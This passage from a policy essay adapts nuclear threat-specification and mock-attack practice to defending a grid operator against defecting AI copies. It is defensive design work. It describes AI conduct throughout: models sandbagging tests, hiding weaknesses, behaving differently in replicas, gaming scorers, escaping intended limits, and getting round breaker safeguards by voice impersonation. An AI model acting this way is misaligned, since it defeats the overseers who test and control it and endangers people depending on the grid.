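The NRC barred the mock attackers from exercises at their home plants. This removed the most obvious problem, that a guard might go easy on his own colleagues, but the company still had an interest in good results. The industry still runs the two mock attack teams that the NRC uses, one through the Nuclear Energy Institute and the other through the power companies Entergy and NextEra. NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise both teams.

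### The 2026 inspection changes

In April 2026 the commissioners approved the largest changes to the exercises since 2004. Inspectors will no longer label exercises effective or ineffective, and a plant won't receive a finding merely because the attackers won. King, the agency's executive director, explains in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that the staff believed the labels had created a "win or lose" mindset and that simulation could distort results. Plants will still have to correct the weaknesses the exercises reveal.

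Plants may also write the attack scenarios. The NRC will choose the target sets, the direction of the attack and the adversary attributes to test, and will have to approve the scenarios. NRC staff also plan to limit how many DBT attributes one scenario can combine, using a scoring method that the industry is developing. They will drop some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow openings, from the exercises and check those in other inspections.

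King maintains that the exercises will still simulate the DBT as far as practicable, as the law requires, and DOE scores its scenarios in a similar way. But a plant has to defeat an adversary with all the attributes in the DBT. If every exercise leaves out some of those attributes, nobody will have tested the plant against that adversary.

King's staff had also asked for two NRC-run exercises per inspection, because a single one may end quickly or test only one line of attack. According to Safford's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners kept the number at one, plus an inspection of an exercise the plant runs itself. A plant that could stop only 70 percent of attacks would pass one exercise 70 percent of the time, but two in a row only 49 percent of the time.

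After 2028 the NRC will stop running exercises and only observe one that the plant conducts. Lyman calls this legally dubious and says the staff had not even offered it as an option. The industry had proposed something similar after 1998, and Orrik called that plan a "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". The law requires the NRC to reduce conflicts of interest that could influence the results. The agency told Gardner that changing the exercises from pass-or-fail tests to training meant such concerns were "significantly reduced" (Gardner 2026, *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants*).

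That answer is only partly convincing. A plant with no score to protect has less reason to rig an exercise, but it still has a reason not to discover a weakness that would cost $37 million to fix. The NRC's three current safeguards against such conflicts, which are independent attackers, standard laser equipment and scenarios written by its own inspectors, don't apply to exercises that the plants run. The commissioners have asked for a transition plan by June 2028, and the change will be safer if the plan keeps at least the independent attackers.

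### What a mock AI adversary would have to be

A mock AI adversary has to be as capable as the one in the threat statement. The grid operator can't test its defences with a team of people, because they couldn't issue 180 commands a minute. It can't use a single copy of the model either, because the statement assumes that 300 may act together. The natural choice is the model the operator already uses, in the same number of copies and with the same tools, documents and permissions. This is an advantage over nuclear exercises, in which guards have to imitate terrorists.

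Testers should first check whether the model matches the statement by giving it eight-hour software tasks and counting how many it completes. If it completes fewer than half, they can use a stronger model or have human experts help it plan the attack.

The mock adversary also has to attack as effectively as it can. Developers train many models to refuse harmful requests, so the operator may need a version without this training, which only the developer can supply. A model disposed to defect would have a reason to fail on purpose, because a weak attack would make the operator trust the defences.

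Testers can estimate how many weaknesses a mock adversary misses or conceals by planting some themselves. Suppose they hide ten in a copy of the control system, such as a password left in a file, and the mock adversary uses or reports only four. It has probably missed or concealed more than half of the real weaknesses too, if those are about as hard to find. A model that recognised the planted weaknesses could pass this check by reporting only those. A second attack team using another developer's model would provide a further check and avoid repeating the Wackenhut problem, in which one company supplied both the guards and the attackers.

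The exercise must not put real systems at risk. Nuclear exercises use blanks and a second squad of guards, and an AI exercise needs a replica of the control room connected to a simulated grid. The replica should have no outside connection, and its credentials should work nowhere else. A separate system that the AI copies can't reach should be able to stop them. The Hugging Face incident shows what can happen without these precautions.

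A model may recognise a replica of the system and behave differently in it. The operator can partly make up for this with small, harmless tests on the live system. Without telling the staff on shift, testers could have a copy of the model send an unauthorised command to a breaker that engineers have disconnected for maintenance. This would show whether staff respond within ten minutes, though not how inventive a real adversary might be.

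Few grid operators could do all this alone. A public body could maintain a mock adversary and take it from one operator to the next, much as the nuclear industry's attack teams travel between plants. The body should not depend on the developer for funding, choice of tests or permission to publish.

### Present tests and what a pass proves

Outside evaluators already test AI models, but they mostly measure what the models can do, and these tests do not show whether a particular organisation could stop those models. The table compares AISI's simulated company networks with a nuclear exercise and with the exercise the grid operator needs.

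| | Nuclear exercise in 2025 | AISI's simulated networks | Exercise for the grid operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Trained team playing the DBT adversary | The model under test | The specified number of copies, with their real permissions |
| Defence | The plant's guards, alarms and barriers | No active defenders or alarms | The operator's staff, monitoring and limits |
| Trials | Two per inspection | Ten per model | Hundreds in the replica, and a few on the live system |
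| What it measures | Whether the plant's plan works | How far the model gets unopposed | How often the whole defence works |

Capability tests still give the operator evidence for the skill entry in the threat statement and help it estimate how long a barrier would delay a model. But the operator also needs to measure how quickly it can respond to an attack, just as a plant needs to time its guards as well as estimate how fast attackers can cut through a door.

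Automated trials can run by the hundred, but staff would tire or learn the pattern if they took part in hundreds of exercises. The operator could run fewer exercises with staff, measure how often they respond correctly and how long they take, and use those results in the automated trials. The operator should also vary the time of the exercises, since staff may be slower at four in the morning.

An exercise that the defence fails proves more than one it passes. If the mock adversary blacks out the simulated region, the operator learns that its defence has a gap and where it is. A pass shows only that the defence stopped the tactics this adversary tried, on the system as it was that day. The NRC's "indeterminate" category is worth copying for cases such as a crash of the replica, where the adversary's failure doesn't show that the defence works.

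A pass may also leave most of the defence untested. Nuclear exercises end when the guards stop the attack, so if they stop it at the fence, nobody learns whether the inner defences work. The Nuclear Energy Institute suggested letting the attackers continue through each layer, and the NRC thought this worth considering. This is easy to do in a replica. Testers can start one set of trials with the monitoring software switched off, another with an employee's password already stolen, and a third with the 15-minute wait on the breakers disabled, and count how often the remaining defences stop the attack.

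## Keeping the specification current

Trials show how well a defence performs against the adversary in the threat statement, but real attackers keep learning after the statement is written, and developers keep releasing better models. The dates of the NRC's revisions show how long a regulator can take to notice that its specified adversary is out of date, settle on a new one and prepare plants for it.

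### Trucks, 1979 to 1996

The first threat statements, drafted in the late 1970s, were based on attacks on other kinds of target because there had been no terrorist attack on an American reactor to study, according to the NRC's *Protection Against Malevolent Use of Vehicles at Nuclear Power Plants* (1994). In March 1979, Minogue and Dircks asked the commissioners to approve stricter protection for plants and shipments with formula quantities of weapons-usable material (*Strengthened Physical Protection Requirements for Fuel Cycle Facilities and Transportation*, 1979). The threat statements entered 10 CFR 73.1 that year.

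The NRC's 1979 design basis threat for sabotage did not include a truck. The agency had proposed vehicle barriers for reactors in the mid-1970s and then dropped them. In 1986 it accepted that a vehicle could break through a chain-link fence, but expected armed guards to limit what the intruders could do next. In 1988, after consulting the National Security Council about truck bombs in the Middle East, it left the threat unchanged and called for contingency plans instead. In June 1991 it rejected a petition to add truck bombs, partly because the United States had seen only one such attack, in 1970. The Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group, had unsuccessfully pressed for better protection since 1987 through letters, testimony and petitions (NCI 1994).

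On 7 February 1993 an intruder drove into the protected area at Three Mile Island (NRC, *Issue 177 Vehicle Intrusion at TMI*), and later that month terrorists set off a truck bomb under the World Trade Center. The NRC's commissioners ordered an expedited rule on 29 June (Taylor, 1994, *Amendments to 10 CFR Part 73*), and it took effect at the end of August 1994, 18 months after the two events. The draft gave plants 360 days to install barriers, but the NRC extended this to 18 months after the industry cited procurement, weather and planned shutdowns. The barriers were therefore due three years after the bombing.

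Part of the delay came about because the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety complained that the staff had not estimated the probability of an attack. The staff answered that nobody could do so credibly. Instead, they assumed that a bomb had gone off in the worst place at one plant, and calculated that it could greatly increase the risk of core damage.

Trucks and explosives had been available all along. To decide how large a bomb to specify, the NRC examined several hundred vehicle bombings around the world from roughly the previous decade. Many of these must have happened before the NRC rejected the petition in 1991, but it had discounted attacks in places with civil unrest. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by discounting an incident because it happened at another company or during a test.

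### Orders and rules after 2001

| Change | Trigger | In force | Time from trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck intrusion and truck bomb | Events of February 1993 | August 1994 | 18 months, plus 18 to install barriers |
| Stronger threat, by order | 11 September 2001 | 29 April 2003 | 19 months |
| General rule, with cyber attack | The same attacks, then the Energy Policy Act of 2005 | 18 April 2007 | 5 years 7 months |
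| Small drones | Staff study from 2017 | No change | About two years to decide |

The 2003 orders took slightly longer than the truck rule. The NRC spent most of that time reviewing intelligence and consulting other agencies and the industry about what the new adversary should be. An order saves time only after the NRC has decided what to require, but it can then be issued very quickly. In February 2002, five months after the attacks, the NRC directed plants to plan for an aircraft crash.

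An order is quicker than a rule because it goes to named companies that already hold licences. The agency doesn't have to publish a draft, and it can send the secret details straight to the people who need them. A rule binds a whole class of plants, including ones that nobody has built, and the public has a right to comment first. In August 2004 the commissioners told their staff to skip the usual planning stage when turning the 2003 orders into a rule, as the NRC explained in its 2005 proposal. The draft still took until November 2005. The NRC then allowed 75 days for comments and added 30 more at the industry's request.

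The final rule took effect four years after the orders. Its main addition was cyber attack, which the draft had not listed as a separate element. Two years later, in March 2009, another rule required power plants to write cybersecurity plans, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Acting quickly meant that for four years plants prepared for an adversary that the public had not been able to comment on. Outsiders had useful suggestions. In 1993 and 1994, commenters on the truck rule had asked for the adversary to include more than one insider, more than one team of attackers, and boats, and all three were added to the public text in 2007. The adversary described there has not changed since, and the security changes the NRC proposed in 2026 would not change it.

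### The decision on drones

The NRC now screens new tactics in five steps, described in its *Technical Analysis of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles for Nuclear Power Plants*. Staff review intelligence reports, assess the tactic in more depth, consult other agencies, and analyse how an attacker could use it against American plants. If the commissioners then want to go further, staff collect outside views and the commissioners decide.

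NRC staff began evaluating small drones in 2017 and stopped after the fourth step of the evaluation. They had found no serious weakness that attackers could exploit with a drone to cause sabotage or theft. They also reasoned that drone video would give attackers no more information than the knowledgeable insider already included in the design basis threat. The Arms Control Association's *NRC Will Not Require Drone Defenses* reports that the NRC announced its decision not to require defenses on 30 October 2019.

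Critics accepted that a small drone could do little damage by itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Decision Leaves U.S. Nuclear Plants Vulnerable to Terrorist Drones* argues that drones could bring in more weapons and explosives than the attackers can carry, distract the guards, and film the fight live. The comparison with an insider answers, at most, the point about filming. Because staff stopped before the step where outsiders contribute, the critics had to make their case after the decision.

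According to the NRC's *Drones and Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2025), nuclear plants have had to report drone sightings since 2024, but their guards still have no authority to shoot drones down.

### How fast an AI threat statement goes stale

A drafter can allow for progress by specifying a stronger adversary than today's. If capability doubles every T months and the next review is R months away, the margin needed is

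2^(R/T)

With a doubling time of four months, a yearly review needs a margin of a factor of 8 (2³), and a review every two years needs a factor of 64 (2⁶).

The best-known measure of capability is METR's time horizon at a 50 percent success rate, and its published doubling times differ a good deal. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days for the series from 2024 onward, 131 days from 2023 onward, and about 196 days for the whole period since 2019. AISI calculated 4.2 months for the time horizon at an 80 percent success rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months.

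| Doubling time | Review every 3 months | Every year | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 2.0 times | 17 times | 295 times |
| 4 months (Anthropic) | 1.7 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 4.2 months (AISI, 80 percent success) | 1.6 times | 7.2 times | 53 times |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 1.6 times | 6.9 times | 48 times |
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 1.4 times | 3.6 times | 13 times |

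The margin needed for two years between reviews is the square of the margin needed for one, so an error in the doubling time matters far more when reviews are rare. With quarterly reviews, the choice of estimate makes little difference.

The table leaves out the time it takes to revise the statement and change the defences. If that takes L months, the margin becomes 2^((R+L)/T). At a four-month doubling time, a yearly review followed by six months of work needs a margin of 23 times instead of 8.

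The margin applies to the grid operator's clause 8, which assumes that each copy can complete eight-hour tasks in half its attempts. With yearly reviews and a four-month doubling time, the margin would raise that to 64 hours. Nobody could test the new figure with METR's current tasks, because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with them. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview has already reached "at least 16 hours", so an operator using a model of that strength would have needed a figure above eight hours from the start.

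METR's figures also depend on its method. In March 2026 it corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. At these growth rates, that is about a month's progress, so the correction matters much less than the choice of doubling time.

AI capabilities in cyber attack may be improving faster than the general trend. AISI found in May 2026 that the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. A statement written in April that left out attacks on industrial control systems, because no model had yet finished AISI's simulated industrial network, would have been out of date a month later.

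### Longer tasks and greater danger

An adversary with eight times the time horizon is not eight times as dangerous. A simple curve shows why. Let H be the time horizon and L the hours a skilled person would need for the attack, and suppose that the chance of success is

p = H / (H + L)

This gives one half when the attack is exactly as long as the horizon, as the definition requires. The rest of the curve is an illustrative assumption.

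| Length of attack | Success with an 8-hour horizon | Success with a 64-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 80% | 97% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 89% |
| 200 hours | 4% | 24% |

The short attack was already likely to work, so the extra skill adds little. The long attack becomes about six times as likely to succeed, and the operator's old defences may fail against it.

Models can also suddenly become able to cause the full consequence. In AISI's simulated company network, the first Mythos Preview completed less than 40 percent more steps on average than Claude Opus 4.6, but it sometimes finished the attack, which Opus 4.6 never did. Someone who tracked only the average number of steps would have underestimated the change.

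Permissions break the link in the other direction, because extra skill helps a copy without switching rights to cause a blackout only if it can use that skill to get around the restriction. The grid operator should therefore ask at each review which routes to a blackout a stronger model would open, and treat the horizon as evidence for the answer. If the shortest undefended route would take a skilled person 100 hours and the horizon is now 8, the horizon will reach 100 hours in

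T × log₂(100 / 8) ≈ 3.6 × T

months, or about 15 months when T is four. The review has to come well before then. The operator runs many copies, and they don't need even odds on each attempt.

### Dates, triggers and limits on deployment

| Remedy | What it asks of developers | What it asks of operators |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review dates | Current test results in time for each review | Repeat the tests and reissue the statement, even in quiet years |
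| Triggers | Notice of new models and of changes to existing ones; prompt reports of incidents | Watch for triggers and finish each revision by a deadline |
| Limits on deployment | Keep the old model available, unchanged, until operators are ready | Do without the new model, or run it with fewer permissions |

Fixed review dates, like those of the NRC's yearly threat review, take little effort and are easy to audit. They ensure that someone reviews the specification, but not that anyone changes it. The NRC considered truck bombs in 1988 and again in 1991, and both times left them out of its design basis threat.

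Some events trigger a review of the specification. The release of a new model is the most convenient trigger, because the developer knows the date in advance. Suppliers also have to notify operators of silent updates, since an updated model is a new adversary that the operator would otherwise not know about. An incident is a strong trigger, but it comes only after something has gone wrong. It should trigger a review wherever it happens, so the break-in at Hugging Face ought to have prompted one at every operator running similar agents.

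The threshold for starting a revision must be low enough that capability does not pass the figure in the statement before the revision is finished. If a revision takes six months and the doubling time is four months, capability will grow 2.8 times (2^(6/4)) during the revision, so the threshold can be no higher than the statement's figure divided by 2.8. METR's tasks give reliable readings only up to 16 hours, so if the statement assumes a horizon of more than about 45 hours (16 × 2.8), a threshold set at that maximum will be too high to measure with them. With the 64 hours of the yearly margin, the maximum would be about 23 hours.

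Limits on deployment have no equivalent in nuclear security. A plant can't stop terrorists from getting better weapons while it finishes a barrier, and American reactors ran for 19 months after September 2001 under a specification that the NRC was replacing. An AI operator can keep its present model, and can keep that model's skill roughly constant by not giving it better tools or more computing power. The exponent in the formula then stops growing for the operator's own copies.

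The loss from delaying a new model depends on what it can be used for in the meantime. The grid operator could let the new model write forecasts on the first day and keep it away from switching until the statement covers it. A company that sells software written by AI would lose more, because its competitors might upgrade at once, so a limit of this kind probably has to apply to all of them. Developers would have to keep running old models for longer than they might like, and an old model may have known flaws, such as a weakness to hidden instructions, that its successor fixes.

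Limits also don't restrict outsiders. Clause 3 of the grid operator's statement includes an outside attacker who works with the copies, and that attacker can use the newest model. The sensible arrangement is to hold back new models until the statement covers them, to revise the statement immediately after a serious incident, and to keep a yearly review, with its margin of 8, for attackers whose models the operator can't restrict.

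The regulator also needs a quick way to change the numbers. Like the NRC, it could issue the new figures as an order and take comments afterwards, but with a comment deadline of months instead of four years. Operators could comply with some orders in minutes by withdrawing a permission, but others would require technicians to visit every substation.

The truck rule shows the risk of relaxing one safeguard because another is on the way. In February 1994 the commissioners decided to let plants leave the doors to their vital areas unlocked. Taylor noted that the staff's earlier advice to unlock some of the doors had relied partly on the coming vehicle barriers, which in the end were not due until 1996. An operator that plans to give a new model wider permissions because of a limit in the circuit breakers should wait until its technicians have installed and tested that limit.

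## What is lost when the adversary exceeds the specification

Regulators can revise a specification on time and still set a value too low. The best-known nuclear example involved a natural hazard rather than an attacker.

### A wave higher than the design value

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the north-east coast of Japan sent a tsunami towards the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had originally designed it for a 3.1-metre tsunami and raised its estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) gives the wave's height as more than 14 metres.

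Three of the six reactors were running that day, and they shut down automatically. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so the plant still needed its cooling pumps, most of which ran on electricity. The earthquake cut off grid power, and diesel generators took over. Within an hour, seawater flooded most of the generators, the switchboards and many of the batteries, and wrecked the pumps that drew cooling water from the sea. All three reactors melted down. More than 80,000 people had to leave the area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan underestimated tsunami threat at Fukushima, U.N. experts say* (2011).

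The generators backed up the grid, and the batteries backed up the generators. But both depended on the water staying below a certain height, so one wave disabled them together. The beta-factor model describes this kind of common-cause failure. One generator at Unit 6 survived because it stood higher than most of the others and was cooled by air instead of seawater, and operators used it to cool Units 5 and 6.

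The flood also disabled instruments, which left operators with little information about the state of the reactors, according to SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*, a summary by a British group that supports nuclear power. The IAEA advised making the layers of protection independent enough that one hazard can't threaten them all at once.

### Why an adversary is different from a wave

A sea wall does not affect the height of the next tsunami. If engineers build the wall for a wave that comes once in a thousand years on average, the chance that a higher one arrives within 40 years is about 4 percent (1 − 0.999⁴⁰). A higher wall lowers that chance.

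An adversary that knows where the protection stops can aim just beyond it. Suppose each of the 14 clauses in the grid operator's threat statement has a 5 percent chance of being too weak, independently of the others. The chance that at least one clause is too weak is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

A defecting AI system could search for a weak clause in the specification during months of ordinary work, whereas a storm or an earthquake would expose one only by chance.

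However, the adversary can exceed only some clauses at will. It can wait thirteen months instead of twelve, or win over two employees instead of one, but it can't choose to be more skilful, and it can start more copies only if it finds the computing power. The drafter should therefore leave the most margin in clauses about timing, tactics and helpers, or choose defences that don't depend on those clauses. For example, a 15-minute wait on the circuit breakers works equally well whether the adversary has waited a month or two years.

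### Specifying the damage instead of the event

US regulators added two sets of requirements for events that exceed a plant's design basis. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered every plant to prepare for losing a large area to fire or explosion, and in 2009 it made the order a rule. In March 2012, a year after Fukushima, it ordered plants to prepare for a long loss of electrical power. Both sets have been in one section, 10 CFR 50.155, since 2019.

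| | Loss of a large area | Loss of power |
|---|---|---|
| Damage the plant must assume | Explosions or fire have destroyed a large part of the plant | The whole site has no alternating current and has lost normal access to its cooling water |
| What staff must be able to do | Fight the fire, limit damage to the fuel and reduce any release | Keep up or restore cooling and containment for as long as necessary, with outside help |
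| Main limit | It doesn't cover damage to the whole site | The NRC wrote it for natural events |

Both sets specify a badly damaged plant and leave the cause open within broad limits, without describing an attacker or a wave height. The NRC reasoned that events beyond the design basis are "unbounded", so no list of them could be complete. Some commenters on the 2019 rule wanted it to name particular dangers, such as cyber attacks on the grid, malicious attacks on the plant and gas pipeline explosions. The NRC declined, because a plant that can cope with the assumed damage has some protection whatever the cause.

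Plants keep portable pumps and generators that staff can connect in different ways. If the batteries fail too, workers can operate a steam-driven pump by hand and read instruments with portable meters that don't rely on the plant's wiring. Staff follow flexible guidelines for much of this work because nobody can know in advance which parts of the plant will still function.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not claim that these measures would work in every case, and acknowledged that someone can always imagine a worse event, such as a meteorite strike. The federal regulation *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* requires plants to protect the portable equipment only against natural events as severe as those in the original design basis. A flood well above that level could therefore ruin the portable pumps along with the fixed ones.

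An earlier version of the NRC's rule would also have required plants to deal with re-evaluated earthquake and flood hazards, and the agency put its cost at about $141 million. The final rule left out this requirement and cost about $7.2 million. The commissioners approved it by three votes to two, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*. They also dropped proposed requirements for drills, staffing, communications and a defined chain of command.

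The NRC reasoned that the 2012 orders already gave adequate protection, so these additions would not increase safety enough to justify imposing them on existing plants. It dealt with the new hazard estimates plant by plant and kept drills in its guidance, to be held every eight years. One commenter had asked for a drill at least every three years, warning that skills would decline between drills.

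The method has a larger weakness if the cause is an adversary. Planners assume no further failures except those the original event causes. That is reasonable for a flood, because a flood does not target the spare pumps. An intruder or a defecting AI system might, and would have good reason to, since the spare pumps keep the damage from becoming a disaster.

These requirements may soon change. In December 2025 the NRC proposed expiry dates for several rules it considered obsolete, including its aircraft rule for new reactors (American Nuclear Society, *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*). Each rule in the package would lapse after one year unless the agency extended it (Federal Register, 2025). The agency withdrew part of the package in January 2026, so it is unclear whether the aircraft rule will lapse. In July 2026 the NRC also proposed a formal definition of "beyond design basis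 event", as part of an effort to focus on "credible, realistic risks" (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

### Running the grid without the model

The grid operator can use the same method. Its equivalent of a plant without power is a control centre that has lost all 300 copies of the model, can't trust any record the copies could have changed, and can't use any outside service that runs the same model. Staff would have to keep the network running in that condition, or restore it after a blackout.

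The operator's staff would need network diagrams on paper, radios that don't depend on the office network, and a clean copy of the control software. Technicians at the substations could report whether each breaker was open or closed, just as plant workers read instruments with portable meters. The operator would also need more people than the 12 usually on shift, and would have to know how fast it could call in the extra staff.

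The operator should protect this reserve better than the NRC requires plants to protect their portable pumps. The clean software should sit on a disconnected device in a locked room, because the adversary in the threat statement can't enter a room. If a software copy could edit the reserve, the operator would lose both the reserve and the original in the same attack.

Eight years between drills would be far too long. Control-room staff who use the model every day may lose the ability to work without it within a year or two, and new recruits may never have had that ability. A yearly drill of several hours, on a replica or during a quiet period, would at least show the operator how many people it needs.

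### Five kinds of loss

When an event exceeds the specification, an organisation can lose protection, the evidence from its past tests, other people's confidence, outside help and the ability to recover. It doesn't always lose all five, and a drafter who treats them as a single "failure" will prepare for the wrong loss.

Protection may fail gradually or all at once. Guards who face one more attacker than they expected may still win, but at Fukushima a flood higher than the plant was designed for disabled several layers of protection together. How badly protection fails depends mainly on how many safeguards rely on the assumption that turned out to be wrong.

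When the adversary exceeds the specification, past test results remain accurate but no longer predict how the defence will perform. If a plant has defeated the DBT adversary in ten exercises, its managers still know little about how it would fare against a force with heavier weapons. They may not realise that the evidence has lost its value, because the record of passed exercises has not changed.

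Other people also base decisions on the specification, often without having seen it. A hospital may buy a small backup generator because it trusts the grid operator, and a regulator may inspect less often. When the specification fails, they can't tell which of its other values are wrong, so they may stop trusting sites that had no problem. By May 2012 every reactor in Japan was idle, including those the tsunami never reached.

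Planners usually arrange as much outside help as a local emergency would need. According to the Congressional Research Service, the nuclear industry has argued that police and other forces would deal with an attack too large for a plant's own guards. But the event that overwhelms the site may also delay outside help. The NRC considered requiring plants to assume that roads would be damaged when they plan for outside supplies, but decided the rule didn't need this much detail.

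Recovery is harder after an attack than after a natural disaster. Engineers who restart a flooded plant have to find what the water damaged. After sabotage, they also have to find anything the saboteur altered that still works, and determine whether the saboteur still has access.

### Three cases at the grid operator

Suppose the grid operator has taken the measures described so far. Its breakers wait 15 minutes before acting on a remote command, two people can skip the wait by turning physical keys, and staff can cut off the copies within 10 minutes of an alarm. The table shows how three adversaries would affect each kind of loss.

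| Loss | Twice as many copies | A skill the statement doesn't list | Defection that includes the responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | The breaker wait still works; staff fall behind on software checks | Fails if the skill gets round the wait | Works in the operator's own region; a blackout may spread from neighbours |
| Past tests | Still valid for the breakers, but not for the software checks | No longer predict the result | Valid for the control room, but not for the joint response |
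| Confidence | Returns after a recount | Staff doubt everything the statement assumes about skill | Every user of the model doubts it at once |
| Outside help | Unaffected | Available, but callers must prove who they are | Mostly missing |
| Recovery | Quick, once staff remove the extra copies | Slow | Slowest, because neighbours can't send power |

In the first case, the company has expanded and nobody has updated the threat statement. The company now runs 600 copies, and 60 of them can issue switching commands. They can send the 60 commands needed for a blackout in 10 seconds instead of 20. The extra speed makes no difference if breakers wait 15 minutes before acting and staff can cancel all the waiting commands in one step.

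The extra copies do more harm in routine work, because doubling their number defeats the safeguards that depend on people's time. If each of the 90 software copies submits one change a day and staff can check 100, they can check every change. With 180 copies, 80 changes a day either pile up or go through unchecked, and an unchecked change might alter the program that raises the alarm.

The operator can discover this problem before any attack by counting its copies. It could also set its login system to refuse credentials to any copy above the number in the statement. If the copies had made more of themselves by finding computers the operator had overlooked, the clause on copying would be wrong, and the operator should suspect its assumptions about skill as well.

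In the second case, the drafter's statement covers software and analysis but omits the ability to imitate a colleague's voice on the telephone. When staff receive a request to skip the breaker wait, they call the substation to confirm the emergency. The control centre's telephones run on the office network, which the software copies maintain. A copy answers in the voice of the engineer on duty, and two honest employees turn their keys to skip the wait. The copies can then complete the attack in 20 seconds.

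No alarm sounds in time, because the commands look like an authorised response to an emergency. Every safeguard worked as its designers intended. The operator's tests don't help either, because the mock adversary never tried this attack. Suppose the defence stops 95 percent of attacks that use listed skills and 20 percent of attacks that use the voice trick. If a share s of attacks uses the trick, the defence stops

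(1 − s) × 0.95 + s × 0.2

of them. If the trick came up at random in 5 percent of attacks, the overall rate would still be about 91 percent. But an adversary that has found the trick will use it every time, so s is 1 and the rate is 20 percent.

Engineers restore power after a wide blackout by first running a few power stations that can start without outside electricity, then reconnecting lines and customers in stages so that supply and demand stay in balance. This takes constant communication between the control centre, the power stations and the substations. Staff would no longer trust the telephones, so the speed of the recovery would depend on the radios in the reserve kit.

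In the third case, the model defects at the same time in the grid operator's control centre, at neighbouring grid operators, and at the developer and cloud provider that would normally help. The chance of this depends on how much the organisations share, as the calculation of the responders' failure showed. The operator's own breakers still have a 15-minute delay, and its staff may well cut off the copies of the model in time.

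The operator could defeat every copy of the AI it was running and still lose the region's power, the outcome its specification was meant to prevent. Electricity networks are connected, so if a neighbour without a breaker wait loses several large lines, the disturbance may spread across the border before anyone can isolate it. Automatic equipment would open some breakers at once, as in any fault.

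Recovery would suffer most. Grid operators often restart a dead network with power from a neighbour, but the neighbours would be dark too. The cloud provider might be unable to supply clean computers, and the developer couldn't safely use its own copies of the model to find out what had gone wrong. A reserve that works without the model would be far more useful here than in the other two cases, because nobody else would have anything to lend.

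### Whether a bound on an AI adversary means anything

The voice trick illustrates a general argument against writing an AI threat statement at all, which is that no specification can bound an adversary that learns and can read the specification. A drafter can list only the skills that somebody has thought of, and a capable system might develop others or combine ordinary skills in ways that nobody tested. If it obtained the document, it would also know which attacks its defenders had left out. Supporters of this argument can cite the Hugging Face incident, in which agents used a published description of their test to guess what the scorer would check.

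The opposing view is that a bound is meaningful as long as AI systems are roughly as capable as skilled people. Such systems would be dangerous mainly because they are numerous, fast and already inside, and an operator can limit all three. The operator knows how many copies it has started and what each may do, and it can make a breaker wait before operating. It can set these limits without guessing how clever the adversary is.

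The disagreement is ultimately about whether a system can use its skill to get more copies, speed or access than the operator has allowed. The limits inside the breakers work however skilled the adversary is, but software barriers may not. The two physical keys are an intermediate case, because a skilled adversary can fool the people holding them.

The record so far only partly supports the more optimistic view. OpenAI's agents found ways to communicate although the company had meant each to work alone, so an operator's belief that its limits hold is weaker evidence than a test of them. But the agents lost their access to Hugging Face when the company locked them out, so at least one enforced limit worked.

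How well the operator can limit the damage also depends on its kind. To cause a blackout, the copies have to send commands through the breakers, and the operator can limit that channel. Sabotage of assigned work has no such channel, because the harm is in the work itself. The operator can limit how many software changes the copies submit, but one harmful change may be enough, so the bound depends on whether human reviewers can recognise the harm.

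That suggests testing separately for each use whether a model is still "roughly human-level". The operator could have a mock adversary hide flaws in, say, 50 software changes and count how many the reviewers find in the time they normally have. If they find 48, the statement's assumptions about skill are probably still useful. If they find 15, the operator should stop relying on the reviewers as a safeguard. A model may exceed human reviewers' ability in software long before it does in electrical engineering, so one result for the whole model would be misleading.

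The threat statement should include the threshold and what happens when a model passes it. For instance, the operator could withdraw the copies' permission to change control software if reviewers miss more than five of 50 flaws. The statement would then stop applying to a particular use at a known point, and the operator wouldn't have to decide in advance whether AI adversaries can be bounded in general.

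Secrecy can't serve the same purpose, because the document may leak. A drafter who takes the pessimists seriously will rely as much as possible on limits that still work after the adversary has read the document.

For the grid operator, then, a bound is meaningful for switching but much more doubtful for software. When systems are far more capable than the people checking them, the pessimists are probably right about everything except physical limits, and even those help only if engineers have correctly understood what they prevent.

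### Whether a written threat makes people complacent

Fukushima also supports a different objection, that people stop worrying about anything worse than the specified threat. According to The Japan Times (2015), the IAEA's final report criticised TEPCO and the Japanese regulators for failing to prevent the accident although they knew that a large tsunami could hit the plant. TEPCO had received higher estimates of the possible wave height, but it took no temporary measures in response, and the regulator didn't require any.

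The IAEA, as quoted by the International Business Times, attributed this partly to a "basic assumption in Japan, reinforced over many decades", that the plants' technical design was robust enough. According to an account reposted by ICSF, a group that supports fishing communities, the emergency generators and battery rooms lacked protection. None of this required a rare failure of judgement, because the plant met its specification and it was easy to treat new estimates as a matter for further study.

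The same can happen to documents about AI safety. Safety cases are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Nuclear, aerospace and other industries have long used them, and AI developers have begun to adopt them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already believed. They argue that a safety case should develop with the system, from early design until the system is retired, and they criticise AI work that treats it mainly as a justification at deployment.

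Their criticism applies only partly to a threat statement, since they point out that safety cases and security cases have traditionally been separate fields. A safety case argues that a system is safe, while a threat statement only describes what the defences must face. But a manager can file and forget either one, and precise numbers may make a threat statement look more authoritative than the evidence justifies.

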